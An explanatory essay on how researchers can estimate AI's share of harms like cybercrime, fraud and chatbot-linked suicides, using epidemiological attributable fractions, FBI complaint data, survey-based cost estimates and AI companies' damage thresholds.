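# Estimating AI's Contribution to a Harm When Single Incidents Cannot Be Attributed

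## What does it mean to say that AI added to a harm?

Artificial intelligence adds to a harm when more of that harm occurs than would have occurred without it. The harm may be money lost to fraud, break-ins to computer systems, or deaths. The AI involved is mostly language models, which write fluent text and working code on request, and related systems that imitate voices and faces. These tools came into wide use after 2022. Criminals use them, and so do the banks, mail providers and police forces that try to stop those criminals. Investigators can seldom tell from a single case how much difference the tools made, so researchers try to estimate the difference across a whole population, using methods from epidemiology, criminology and economics.

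*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) points out that some AI companies have named levels of damage at which they would add safeguards to their models. Applying such a rule requires some idea of how much damage there would have been anyway.

The counterfactual is what would have happened over the same period if the AI systems in question had not been available. AI's contribution, written C below, is the share of the harm that would not have occurred in the counterfactual. If fraud costs a country $100 million in a year and would have cost $80 million without AI, C is 20%. If it would have cost $110 million without AI, C is −10%, because AI prevented more harm than it caused.

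An estimate of C means little unless we know which AI systems are "in question", that is, which ones the counterfactual removes. Mail providers filtered spam with machine learning long before chatbots existed, so a counterfactual with no AI at all would remove those filters too. If the counterfactual removes only one company's model, offenders would mostly switch to a rival's. The contribution of each model alone could therefore be close to zero even when the contribution of all of them together is large.

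### Why single cases resist attribution

In business email compromise, an attacker poses by email as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. For example, a bookkeeper receives a polite email about a supplier's new bank account and pays the next invoice into it. The only evidence left is the email and a bank record. A few sentences of competent English do not reliably show who or what wrote them, and a practised fraudster could have written the same ones. The sender may have used a language model to draft the email, or only to translate it or work out from public documents who supplies whom, and may have done the rest by hand or with older software.

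Investigators of hacking have more evidence to work with, which the essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reviews. Malware left on a victim's machine sometimes contains traces of an AI coding tool, or instructions to query a language model during the attack. System logs may show commands arriving faster than anyone could type them. But attackers can fake or suppress these signs, and many incidents are never investigated thoroughly enough to find them. The best evidence is in AI companies' logs, which show what users asked for, but these cover only models that run on the company's own servers. If an attacker downloads an open-weight model (one whose files anyone may copy and run), its maker has no log of the use. If an attacker splits the work among several companies' models, each company can see only part of it.

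This problem does not arise for a few diseases that have only one possible cause. Lawyers call them signature diseases. Asbestosis is one, because only asbestos causes it. Even then, the diagnosis can be doubtful. Schachtman Law's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026) objects that asbestosis often looks in the clinic just like lung scarring from other causes. Most frauds that AI assists have no signature, because people committed the same kinds of fraud for decades without AI.

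Even if investigators are lucky enough to prove that a model wrote the bookkeeper's email, they have shown only that AI was involved. It is harder to determine whether, without AI, a person would have written and sent such an email, and whether the bookkeeper would have paid in response. Investigators can't answer either question from traces on a hard disk, because both concern events that did not happen.

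### From involvement to contribution

For a population the two questions come apart neatly, and a little algebra connects them. It needs four quantities.

The involvement share, p, is the share of attempts in which the offender used AI, whether or not it made a difference. The relative effect, r, is the harm per AI-assisted attempt divided by the harm per unassisted attempt. Researchers have measured it in trials for some kinds of attack. The volume ratio, v, is the number of attempts with AI available divided by the number there would have been without it. Finally, d is the factor by which AI-aided defence changes the harm per attempt. If AI-based filters and payment checks cut the average loss per attempt by a fifth, d is 0.8.

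Let N be the number of attempts in the counterfactual and h the average harm each one does. The counterfactual harm is then N·h. With AI available, offenders make v·N attempts. A share 1 − p of these are unassisted and do harm d·h each; a share p are AI-assisted and do r·d·h each. Adding them up gives

observed harm = v·N × d·h × [(1 − p) + p·r] = N·h × v·d·(1 + p(r − 1)).

C is one minus the counterfactual harm divided by the observed harm. N and h cancel, which leaves

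C = 1 − 1/(v·d·(1 + p(r − 1))).

Because of this cancelling, one can in principle find AI's share of a harm without knowing how large the harm is, although converting the share into dollars still requires knowing the total. Three cases show how the formula behaves.

| Situation | p | r | v | d | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes half the messages; nothing else changes | 51% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
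| Offenders also make a fifth more attempts | 51% | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | about 17% |
| AI-aided defence also cuts harm per attempt by a fifth | 51% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | about −4% |

In the first row, AI writes 51% of the messages, about what researchers have estimated for spam, but it adds no harm because offenders have only changed their tools and get the same results from the same number of attempts. In the second row, AI raises the harm from $100 million to $120 million, and the extra $20 million is a sixth of the new total. The value of p doesn't affect this result. As long as AI-assisted and unassisted attempts do equal harm, the involvement share drops out of the formula, and all of C comes from volume. In the third row, the better defence reduces the $120 million to $96 million, which is $4 million less than the harm would have been without AI.

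The third row also shows why two honest people can give opposite answers. If offenders had no AI but defenders kept theirs, the harm would be $80 million instead of $96 million. The gross effect of AI, which counts only offenders' use, is therefore $16 million, again about 17% of the harm. The net effect, which also counts defenders' use, is −4%. A company deciding whether to keep criminals off its model needs the gross figure, while a government asking whether AI has made its citizens worse off needs the net one. Lukosiute and colleagues leave open whether AI's net effect on cybercrime is harmful or beneficial, and think it could turn out to be beneficial.

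They also set up the problem as a baseline level of damage multiplied by the percentage that AI adds to it. This percentage is easy to confuse with AI's share of the total damage, though converting between them is simple. If AI adds 20% to the baseline, it contributes about 17% of the total, because the total includes the addition. If AI doubles the damage, it contributes 50%.

Of the formula's inputs, r is the most likely to mislead. It should be the harm an attempt does with AI relative to the harm the same attempt would do without it. Suppose AI doesn't help anyone, but skilled offenders, who steal twice as much per attempt as unskilled ones, are the first to use it. If they make half of all attempts, comparing AI-assisted with unassisted attempts gives r = 2, and the formula returns C = 33% when the true value is zero. A randomised trial can come close to measuring the right ratio, but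 a comparison of real-world frauds usually can't.

The quantities are also not independent. AI may make attempts so easy that offenders send out many poor ones. Suppose v is 2, 60% of attempts are AI-assisted, and each of those does half the harm of an unassisted one. For every 100 attempts in the counterfactual there are now 200, of which 80 do full harm and 120 do half, so the harm rises from 100 to 140 and C is about 29%. A tool that makes worse scams than people do can therefore still add substantially to the total. However, doubling the attempts need not double the losses, because a victim can lose the same savings only once. The formula leaves out this limit unless someone adjusts r or h for it.

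### Epidemiology's version, and an objection to it

Epidemiologists have worked on the same problem for much longer. They start from the relative risk, RR, which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. The attributable fraction among the exposed is (RR − 1)/RR. Smokers get lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, so the fraction is about nine tenths. For a population with both exposed and unexposed people, they multiply this fraction by Pc, the share of cases who were exposed, which gives Pc(RR − 1)/RR. An equivalent formula, which Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* traces to Levin in 1953, is p(RR − 1)/(1 + p(RR − 1)), where p is the share of the whole population that was exposed.

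Setting v = 1 and d = 1 in the formula for C gives Levin's expression, with r in place of RR. The two population forms agree only if Levin's form uses the AI-assisted share of attempts and the other uses the AI-assisted share of harm. If half of all attempts are AI-assisted and r = 2, Levin's form gives 0.5/1.5, or a third. AI-assisted attempts then do two thirds of the harm, and the other form multiplies that share by one half, which also gives a third. Someone who took the two thirds from fraud reports and put it into Levin's form as if it were a share of attempts would get 40%.

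Epidemiology can mostly do without v and d. Smoking does not create additional people who could get lung cancer, and (second-hand smoke aside) one person's smoking doesn't change a neighbour's risk. AI can have both kinds of effect. It can lead to attempts that nobody would otherwise have made, and it changes the outcome of unassisted attempts, since a handwritten scam must now get past an AI-based filter. Comparing AI-assisted attempts with unassisted ones in the present world can therefore give r at best. Estimating v and d requires a comparison with a world, or a time or place, in which AI was absent or scarcer.

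Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, noticed that textbooks used the name "attributable fraction" for different quantities, a further difficulty that also affects C. Some textbooks meant the share of cases that would not have occurred by a given date without the exposure, which Greenland and Robins call the excess fraction. Others meant the etiologic fraction, the share of cases in which the exposure played a causal part. If an exposure makes someone ill at 50 who would otherwise have fallen ill at 55, it has played a causal part. But if we count cases when everyone has reached 60, that person is not an excess case, because they would have fallen ill by then anyway.

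Their main example is a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a weapons test. Over twenty years 24 of them develop leukaemia, where 18 would have done so without the exposure, and six of the cases fall in the last five years. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. If the radiation caused mutations in six men and had no effect on the others, the etiologic fraction is also 25%. If it instead aged every man's marrow by five years, all 24 fell ill sooner than they would have, and the etiologic fraction is 100%. Both mechanisms produce the same counts, so comparing totals cannot show which one occurred, even in a larger study.

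C is an excess fraction. A retired teacher might lose her savings in March to an AI-written scam when she would otherwise have lost them in October to an ordinary one. AI helped cause her loss by bringing it forward seven months, but her loss adds nothing to C over the calendar year. It does add to C over the half-year to June. The definition of C must therefore specify the period, which determines the answer for harms that everyone eventually suffers. Greenland and Robins give the extreme example of Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies. The disease killed practically all of them, but its excess fraction over 120 years is zero because they would all have died by then anyway.

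If AI only causes harm and never prevents it, the excess fraction is at most the etiologic fraction, which is at most the share of cases that involved AI. AI can be involved in half of these frauds and still have added almost nothing to fraud. If AI also prevents harm, C can be zero even when AI ruined many people and saved equally many others.

Two more of their points apply to AI. First, fractions for different causes can add up to more than one. Some lung cancers need both asbestos and smoking, and these count in full towards each cause. Likewise, a fraud that needed both a cloned voice and a stolen customer list counts in full towards both. So if AI's contribution is 30%, the contributions of other causes can still add up to more than 70%. Second, the fractions depend on circumstances. The gene for phenylketonuria leads to severe mental disability only in people who eat enough of a certain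 amino acid, so the gene's attributable fraction approaches zero where diets are uniformly low in that amino acid. Similarly, a value of C for one country in one year depends on that country's banks, filters and criminals, and it may not hold in another country.

### What a population figure implies about one case

Courts have had to decide how much a statistic about a group shows about one member of it. In American civil cases, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the injury. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) state that epidemiology does not address the cause of an individual's disease. They add that judges nonetheless use group figures to decide individual cases. If the relative risk is above two, the attributable fraction is above 50%, so judges reason that the exposure more likely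 than not caused the disease in any similar person who was exposed and has the disease. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes a 1982 ruling in which a federal court in California applied this reasoning to a nerve disorder that followed swine flu vaccination.

The best-known application concerns Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that about 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took between 1957 and 1982. Two children born with shortened limbs sued the maker. Such defects occur in roughly one birth in a thousand without the drug. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1995), the appeals court held that the plaintiffs had to show a rate of more than two in a thousand among women who took it. None of their statistical experts claimed a rate that high, and they lost. The court conceded in a footnote that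 its rule would inevitably produce injustice. If a drug less than doubles a risk, the people it injures can never recover damages, but a rule that compensated everyone exposed would pay many people the drug had not harmed.

Green and colleagues set out several assumptions needed to apply a group's relative risk to one person. The association has to be causal, and the person has to resemble the people in the study in dose and in other risks. The exposure must not merely have hastened a disease that would have occurred anyway, because the relative risk then understates the chance that the exposure played a part. The exposure must also not interact with another cause, as asbestos does with smoking. Evidence about the individual can shift the threshold too. If genes account for half the background cases of a disease and a test rules them out for this patient, a relative risk of 1.5 in the study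 becomes 2 for the patient. Some courts therefore refuse to treat a relative risk of 2 as a cut-off. A federal court in New Jersey held in 2002 that a judge should weigh it together with the rest of the evidence, and that reaching it does not alone settle causation.

The second row of the table shows how this reasoning would affect victims of AI-assisted fraud. For every 100 attempts that would have occurred without AI, there are 120 with it, of which about 61 are AI-written. A victim who knows nothing about how the fraudster worked has a 17% chance of being one of the 20 additional cases. If all 20 are AI-written, a victim who can prove that AI wrote the message has a chance of about 33%. Both chances are below 50%, so every claim fails under the more-likely-than-not rule, even though a sixth of all the losses would not exist without AI. If the volume instead rose by 60%, with 70% of attempts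 AI-written, the chance for a victim with proof would be 54%. All of those victims would then succeed, including the nearly half who would have lost their money anyway.

Paying each claimant in proportion to the probability would avoid the jump, and Greenland and Robins discuss such a proposal for people exposed to radiation. Their own objection still applies, because somebody has to choose which fraction to pay. The excess fraction would underpay everyone whose harm the exposure only hastened, and nobody can estimate the etiologic fraction without strong assumptions about mechanism. The excess fraction is the right measure for planning and policy, which depend on the number of additional victims, and C is good enough for that purpose. For one named victim, C is a starting probability, to be revised using whatever else is known about the case.

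### Why nobody can read AI's contribution off a list of incidents

Journalists, researchers and lawyers have collected a growing number of cases in which AI was present when something went wrong. The number of cases does not measure how much harm AI added, and suicide among chatbot users is the clearest example of why.

WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* reports 727,000 suicides that year. The global rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to UN News (2025), and it changes little from year to year. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives a rate of 9.0 for 2019. Suppose that a billion people use chatbots, that they die by suicide at the global rate, and that chatbots have no effect on them. About 90,000 of them would still die by suicide each year, or about 1,700 a week. Users are not a random sample of the world's population, and regional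 rates range from 4.0 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, so the expected number might instead be 40,000 or 115,000 a year.

Many of those people would have used a chatbot in their last days simply because they used one on most days, and some would have written to it about their despair. Each such death is a tragedy and leaves a transcript. A reporter who found a hundred of them would have found about one in nine hundred of the deaths expected from coincidence alone. If the number of users had doubled over the previous two years, the number of coincidences would have doubled too, and the list of known cases could have grown at the same rate with no change in anybody's risk.

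Suppose next that chatbots do have an effect. If they raise the suicide rate among users by 5%, 94,500 users die by suicide. If they lower it by 5%, because some people find comfort or get directed to help, 85,500 do. Both totals are far larger than the number of cases any list will include. No list will include the 4,500 people who are alive in the second case because of a chatbot, since nothing happened to them that anyone would report. We can't tell the two cases apart without the suicide rate among comparable people who do not use chatbots, or among the same people before they did, and a list of deaths among users contains neither.

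A transcript can still matter a great deal in an individual case. If it shows that a chatbot encouraged a person's suicide or explained a method, it is evidence that the chatbot helped cause that death and that chatbots can contribute to deaths in this way. It doesn't show how often this happens or how many deaths the same product prevents.

For some harms, a list of incidents is nearly enough to show that a suspected cause added to them. The court in the Bendectin case gave the example of fifty strangers who eat at one restaurant and fall ill the same night. Nobody needs a control group to see a common cause, because the expected number of independent food poisonings among them in one evening is close to zero. Malware that consults a language model in the middle of an attack is similar in that none existed before language models, so every confirmed specimen adds to the count. But criminals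 were already stealing the same things with older malware, so some of the thefts they commit with the new kind would have happened anyway.

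## How large must AI's effect be before crime figures can show it?

If a list of incidents cannot show how much harm AI added, researchers can watch the total instead. If AI added a fifth to the world's cybercrime, whether they noticed would depend partly on how well they know the total and partly on how well they can measure its changes from year to year. They can measure those changes well even if their estimate of the total is badly wrong.

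The total is poorly known. Lukosiute and colleagues at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, reviewed 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs the world each year, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The highest come from three economic models that the RAND Corporation published in 2018, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Two of the models estimate how much value an attack could destroy but leave out the chance that an attack happens. The third takes the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents, most of them unusually severe, and applies it to whole industries. Its total is about 22% of world GDP. Lukosiute and colleagues treat all three as theoretical maximums and make their own estimate.

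### How the $500 billion estimate works

The estimate covers attacks on computers and online fraud. It includes stolen money, cleanup costs and spending on defence, but not lost trade secrets, damaged reputations or distress.

For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues start from a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous twelve months 43% of firms had noticed a breach or attack, and 16% of those suffered some harm from it, such as stolen money or corrupted files. The worst incident cost each harmed firm £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three figures and converting to dollars gives about $726 per firm, averaged over all firms including those that lost nothing. The rest of the calculation scales this up to the world:

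$726 × 3 × 1.4 million firms × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion.

The estimate uses a multiplier of 3 because the survey has costs only for each firm's worst incident, while the average attacked firm reported about 20 attacks. The total would be about $59 billion if only the worst incident were costly (a multiplier of 1), and about $1.2 trillion if all 20 were equally bad. The choice of 3 reflects an expectation that a firm's worst incident accounts for much of its losses. The 1.8 extends the figure to the public sector, and the 32 extends it from the UK to the world, both assuming that losses are proportional to GDP. Some inputs are rounded differently in different places, so the product can be anywhere from $164 billion to $179 billion, and the reported figure is $200 billion.

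For individuals, they use a survey of about 10,000 American adults that Breen, Herley and Redmiles ran in 2020. It covered six kinds of cybercrime. Multiplying the share of people hit by each kind by the average loss, and adding up, gives $49 per adult per year. Bank and card fraud makes up $38 of this, because 1.08% of respondents lost an average of $3,546 to it. Then

$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million adults × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion.

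The 1.25 adjusts for inflation, and the 3.8 is world GDP divided by American GDP. The 0.30, the weakest input, is the six kinds' share of all cybercrime against individuals, estimated from complaints to the FBI. Lukosiute and colleagues note that this share fell from 30% in 2019 to 14% in 2024, and their table lists 14%, but the formula beside it uses 30%. With 14%, the result would be about $444 billion. The table gives $240 billion, which neither share produces, and the final sum uses $200 billion.

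For defence, they use about $200 billion, based on three market-research figures for global security spending in 2024 that range from $155 billion to $244 billion. They count only half of the $200 billion because some of it pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes.

| Part | Inputs from data | Inputs that are judgement | Result used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 43%, 16%, £8,260, exchange rate, 1.4 million firms | × 3 for other incidents, × 1.8 for the public sector, × 32 for the world | $200 billion |
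| Individuals | $49 per adult, × 1.25 for inflation, 267 million adults | ÷ 0.30 for other crimes, × 3.8 for the world | $200 billion |
| Defence | about $200 billion of security spending | half of it is defence | $100 billion |

The sum is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The interval expresses subjective uncertainty and is not calculated from errors in the inputs, but it still looks about right. Using 14% instead of 30% would raise the total to roughly $740 billion, and using 10 instead of 3 for the other incidents would raise it to nearly $900 billion. Neither change is absurd, and either result stays inside the interval. The estimate is good enough to reject totals of $10 billion or $10 trillion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a guide to the order of magnitude.

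### Why complaints mislead

Complaints to the police seem to provide more reliable data, because officials count them every year. In the United States, victims of online crime can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2024 IC3 Annual Report* records 859,532 complaints, of which 256,256 involved an actual loss, and reported losses of $16.6 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues show that this figure gives only a rough idea of the world total. They multiply it by 3.8 to go from the United States to the world, which gives $63 billion, then divide by the reporting rate, the share of incidents that reach the FBI. That rate is poorly known. The head of IC3 said that in 2016 only 10% to 12% of American victims complained, though the basis for that figure is unclear. Britain's National Crime Agency puts the British rate at around 14%. At a rate of 10%, the world total is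 about $630 billion, nine times the $70 billion total at 90%, a rate they consider extreme.

The division also assumes that unreported losses are as large, on average, as reported ones. People who lose $200,000 probably report it more often than people who lose $200, in which case complaints capture a larger share of the money than of the victims. As a rough check, the survey-based estimate implies that about $275 billion was actually taken, $200 billion from individuals and $75 billion from businesses. The FBI's figure would agree with this if complaints captured about 23% of the money lost, which is about twice the share of victims who report and quite believable.

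A constant reporting rate would not distort the trend in recorded losses. Recorded losses equal q × H, where H is true losses and q is the share of them that victims report. If q rises from 10% to 12%, recorded losses rise by 20% even if true losses stay the same. A shift from one end of the IC3 head's estimate to the other could therefore be mistaken for a 20% AI effect. A shift in the opposite direction could hide such an effect, because if true losses rise by 20% while q falls from 12% to 10%, recorded losses do not change.

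Many ordinary events could change q by this much, such as a publicity campaign, a simpler reporting form, or a large bank starting to send its defrauded customers to the FBI's website. News stories about AI scams could also do so, which would be a particular problem for researchers because reporting would then rise at the same time as criminals' use of AI.

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), reported losses rose by 26% in 2025 to $20.9 billion, and complaints rose by 17% to just over a million. A rise in q from 10% to 12.6% would by itself produce the whole increase in losses. In 2024, reported losses rose by 33% while complaints fell by 2.4%, according to a news report, Gov1's *FBI* (2025). The average loss per complaint therefore rose by about 36%. An increase in the number of people reporting cannot explain that rise. Perhaps victims with large losses became more likely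 to report, or perhaps criminals stole more from each victim, but complaint totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Definitions also change. In 2024 the FBI counted crimes against children as a separate crime type, with 4,472 complaints. In 2025 it made that category a tag that staff add to complaints filed under another type. (It also published figures for a new tag for complaints that mention AI.) Since each complaint has exactly one type, several thousand such complaints must now be counted under other categories, which look larger than they would have under the old rule.

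### What the damage thresholds imply

AI companies have named very different levels of damage. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, refers to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's original policy mentioned a similar level, but later versions give no explicit figure. xAI and SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, both use $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to add to cybercrime to reach such amounts in a year, using their central estimate of $500 billion. The outer columns below show the same calculation for the two ends of their interval.

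| Extra damage in a year | If the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Even a small percentage increase in cybercrime adds up to a large sum. High estimates of the damage from WannaCry, the computer worm that spread worldwide in 2017, are about $10 billion. AI could match that every year by adding 2% to ordinary cybercrime, spread over so many small thefts that nobody would connect them. Even a 20% increase could come from criminals doing what they already do somewhat more efficiently. The 20% figure assumes that OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" starts at $100 billion, but it arguably starts at $200 billion, which would need a 40% increase.

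The accuracy of the percentages also depends on the $500 billion baseline, which estimates the damage that occurred rather than the damage that would have occurred without AI. Firms in the 2025 UK survey were describing a year in which criminals already had chatbots. If AI had by then raised the total by 20%, losses without AI would have been about $417 billion, and the baseline would already include $83 billion of damage added by AI.

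A yearly total may not be the right figure to compare with these thresholds. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk partly by property damage of more than $1 billion "arising from a single incident". A million frauds of $1,000 each add up to $1 billion but do not meet that definition. Anterola and colleagues also point out that the $500 billion includes defence spending, while the law counts only damage to property. The 0.2% figure therefore expresses the law's dollar amount as a share of cybercrime costs, and cannot show whether anyone has met the legal threshold.

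Other rules fit cumulative harm better. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which Anterola and colleagues quote, refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. That is close to the counterfactual used here, but the threshold has no number attached. OpenAI's thresholds for cyber capabilities describe what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish, and do not specify a counterfactual. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks as a risk that developers must assess. Lukosiute and colleagues think this could cover AI that multiplies small attacks as well as AI that enables a single enormous attack.

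### An unknown level and a visible change

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that global damage estimates are too uncertain for anyone to detect the increments AI might cause. This is correct for the totals that now exist. Their interval is $900 billion wide, nine times the largest increment in the table. If researchers made a new estimate each year from different surveys and guesses, the totals could easily differ by more than $100 billion even if the actual damage had not changed.

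The width of the interval is not the best reason for the conclusion, however, because most of it comes from multipliers that a researcher could keep the same next year. Suppose the 3 in the business calculation ought to have been 6. The estimate is then half what it should be this year and half what it should be next year, and the percentage change between the years is exactly right. In general, let a measured total be k × H, where H is the true harm and k gathers up all the errors of scale. The ratio of two years' measurements is

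(k₂ × H₂) ÷ (k₁ × H₁),

and if k is the same in both years it cancels. A series that records a tenth of all fraud can show a 20% rise perfectly well, provided it goes on recording a tenth. The guesses about other incidents, the public sector and the rest of the world all cancel in this way if they hold equally well in both years. Two kinds of error do not cancel. One is drift in k, which includes changes in the reporting rate, in definitions and in the wording of survey questions. The other is chance variation in who ends up in a sample.

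Chance differences between samples are enough to hide the smaller changes. In the American survey, 1.08% of 10,000 people, or about 108, had lost money to bank or card fraud. Even if nothing had really changed, the number of victims found in two such surveys would typically differ by about 14%, and one time in twenty by more than 27%. Assuming simple random sampling, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, researchers would need to interview about 40,000 people each year to detect a 20% rise in the number of victims. They would need about 3.6 million for a 2% rise and about 360 million for a 0.2% rise, which is more than the 267 million adults in the United States. Detecting a change in average losses would take even larger samples, because amounts lost vary far more from person to person.

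No survey will ever detect a 0.2% effect, and detecting a 2% effect is out of reach in practice. But a government could pay for 40,000 interviews a year, which would be enough to detect a 20% rise if the questions stayed identical. It would not need to know what cybercrime costs worldwide.

Counting every complaint about one type of crime avoids sampling error. Business email compromise, the fraud in which a bookkeeper pays a false supplier, is a good candidate because the FBI published the same definition of it in 2024 and 2025. Complaints rose 16% between those years, from 21,442 to 24,768, and reported losses rose 10%, from $2.77 billion to $3.05 billion. If complaints arrive independently of one another, chance would change their number by only about 1%, so something other than chance caused the increase.

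Complaints about business email compromise may have risen only because victims reported more of these crimes. Complaints of all types together rose by 17%, and the share that concerned business email compromise stayed at about 2.5%, which would be consistent with people becoming more willing to report crime in general. But the increase was uneven. Complaints of phishing and spoofing fell by 1%, while complaints about criminals posing as government officials rose by 87%. To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure the reporting rate, for instance by asking a random sample of victims each year whether they had complained to the FBI. Or they could use records that do not depend on victims reporting the crime, such as a bank's log of payments it blocked, as long as the bank kept its blocking rules unchanged.

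A narrow series also shows AI's effect more clearly if that effect is concentrated in a few kinds of crime. Suppose AI had raised losses from business email compromise by 20% in 2024 and had affected nothing else. On that year's figures, the increase would be about $550 million, or 3.3% of all losses reported to the FBI. Total reported losses grew by between 21% and 64% a year from 2020 to 2025, so an extra 3.3% would go unnoticed. The same increase would be easier to see as a 20% rise in losses from business email compromise alone.

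A narrower series, though, can mislead more easily when criminals switch from one type of crime to another. If a gang switches from romance scams to invoice fraud because a language model makes the emails easy to write, business email compromise rises, romance fraud falls, and the total may not change. A researcher who looked only at business email compromise would count the whole rise as added harm. Tracking several related types of crime together guards against this, but it dilutes the effect again.

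Knowing AI's percentage effect on one crime also does not show whether AI has crossed a threshold in dollars. That requires the worldwide level of the crime, which nobody knows to within a factor of several. A threshold stated as a percentage would avoid this problem. Lukosiute and colleagues propose that a panel of experts judge whether AI has raised the damage from a given category of crime by, say, 20%.

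## How much can be learned from cases labelled as involving AI?

Complaint totals do not show why a crime increased, even when they are accurate. A more direct approach is to label and count the cases that involved AI, as victims, online platforms and AI companies have all begun to do. This count can measure the involvement share, p, but only if whoever labels the cases can tell when an offender used AI.

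### What fraud victims notice

The FBI published figures on AI for the first time in its report for 2025. Of 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) were tagged "AI related". These complaints accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.877 billion in reported losses.

The tag means only that a complaint refers to artificial intelligence. FBI analysts review complaints and add descriptions where appropriate, but they rely largely on the victim's own account. A bookkeeper who never suspected that a model wrote a fake supplier's email will not mention AI, so her complaint goes untagged. Complaints can also be tagged when no AI was used. A grandfather who sent bail money to a caller posing as his grandson may decide afterwards that criminals had cloned the voice, although callers fooled grandparents by acting long before cloning was possible. Someone who put his savings into a fake "AI trading robot"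 will also mention AI, even if the swindlers used none.

The tagged share differs a great deal between crimes:

| Crime type | Share of complaints tagged | Share of losses tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance fraud | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Fake technical support | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | 1.0% |
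| Phishing and spoofing | 0.4% | 4.8% |

Phishing and business email compromise have the lowest shares of complaints tagged as involving AI, even though both rely heavily on short written messages, which language models produce easily. Researchers estimate that models write about half of all spam, but only one in 240 phishing complaints mentions AI. In investment fraud, by contrast, the victim may have watched a faked video of a celebrity or been offered an AI product as bait. The ranking seems to reflect how visible AI was to the victim more than how often criminals used it. The complainant's age may also matter. People aged 60 and over mention AI in 1.6% of their complaints and those aged 17 or under in 2.7%, though the two groups also report different crimes.

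Investment fraud losses labelled as involving AI were $632 million, out of more than $8 billion in total. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap does not demonstrate it, because it would look the same if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

The 22,364 tagged complaints are a minimum for the number that involved AI only if victims missed more AI cases than they tagged wrongly. Correcting the count would require both error rates, and nobody has measured either. But even if half the tags were wrong, the count would be too low as long as AI was involved in more than 1.1% of the 986,000 untagged complaints, and the findings on spam make that very likely. In practice, then, at least 2.2% of complaints involved AI, though that minimum is too low to be of much use.

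The average loss is about $39,900 in the tagged complaints and $20,300 in the untagged ones. This doesn't show that AI doubles the harm a fraud does, which would be a value of 2 for r, the relative effect, because the tagged group contains far more investment frauds, which are expensive with or without AI. The FBI gives a crime type for 13,496 of the tagged complaints, with total losses of $799 million. If each had involved the average loss for its type, the total would have been about $667 million. Accounting for crime type therefore reduces the difference from about 100% to 20%. Even the 20% may only mean that people who lose more money look harder into what happened to them and write longer complaints.

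### How $893 million became $6.3 billion

Most victims never complain to the FBI. To allow for them, the July update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies each of the FBI's loss figures by 7.1. This raises total losses from $20.877 billion to $148.2 billion, and losses tagged as involving AI from $893 million to $6.3 billion. The multiplier is one divided by 14%, the share of fraud victims in a 2017 government survey who said they had told the police.

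Using it this way assumes that the 14% of victims who report lost 14% of the money. Suppose that 90 people lose $1,000 each and one in ten reports it, while 10 people lose $100,000 each and half report it. Then 14 of the 100 victims have reported, as in the survey. But they lost $509,000 of the $1,090,000 stolen, or 47%, so the right multiplier for dollars is 2.1.

The survey gives some reason to expect a pattern of this kind. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan 2021) reports that victims who went to the police had lost more on average than those who did not. The average loss among all victims was $1,090, and the average in the FBI's tagged complaints was about 37 times as large. Reporting also varied by type of fraud, from 9% for fake charities to 37% for romance scams and impostors posing as relatives or friends. The survey included too few victims of investment fraud to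 give a reporting rate for it, and investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-tagged losses. It also left out frauds against businesses. The 14% is the share of victims who told the police. About 10% contacted a federal consumer agency, a category that included the FBI's complaint center, the tax authority, the Federal Trade Commission and several others.

In its original March report, the Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that people may be more likely to report large losses. It still uses a 14% reporting rate because no national estimate exists for the share of lost dollars that is reported, and it describes the resulting $6.3 billion as a floor. But the report also cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack contacted law enforcement. That rate would lower the estimate to $3.4 billion. The reporting rates it lists range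 from 2.6% to 43%, which would give estimates from $34 billion down to $2.1 billion.

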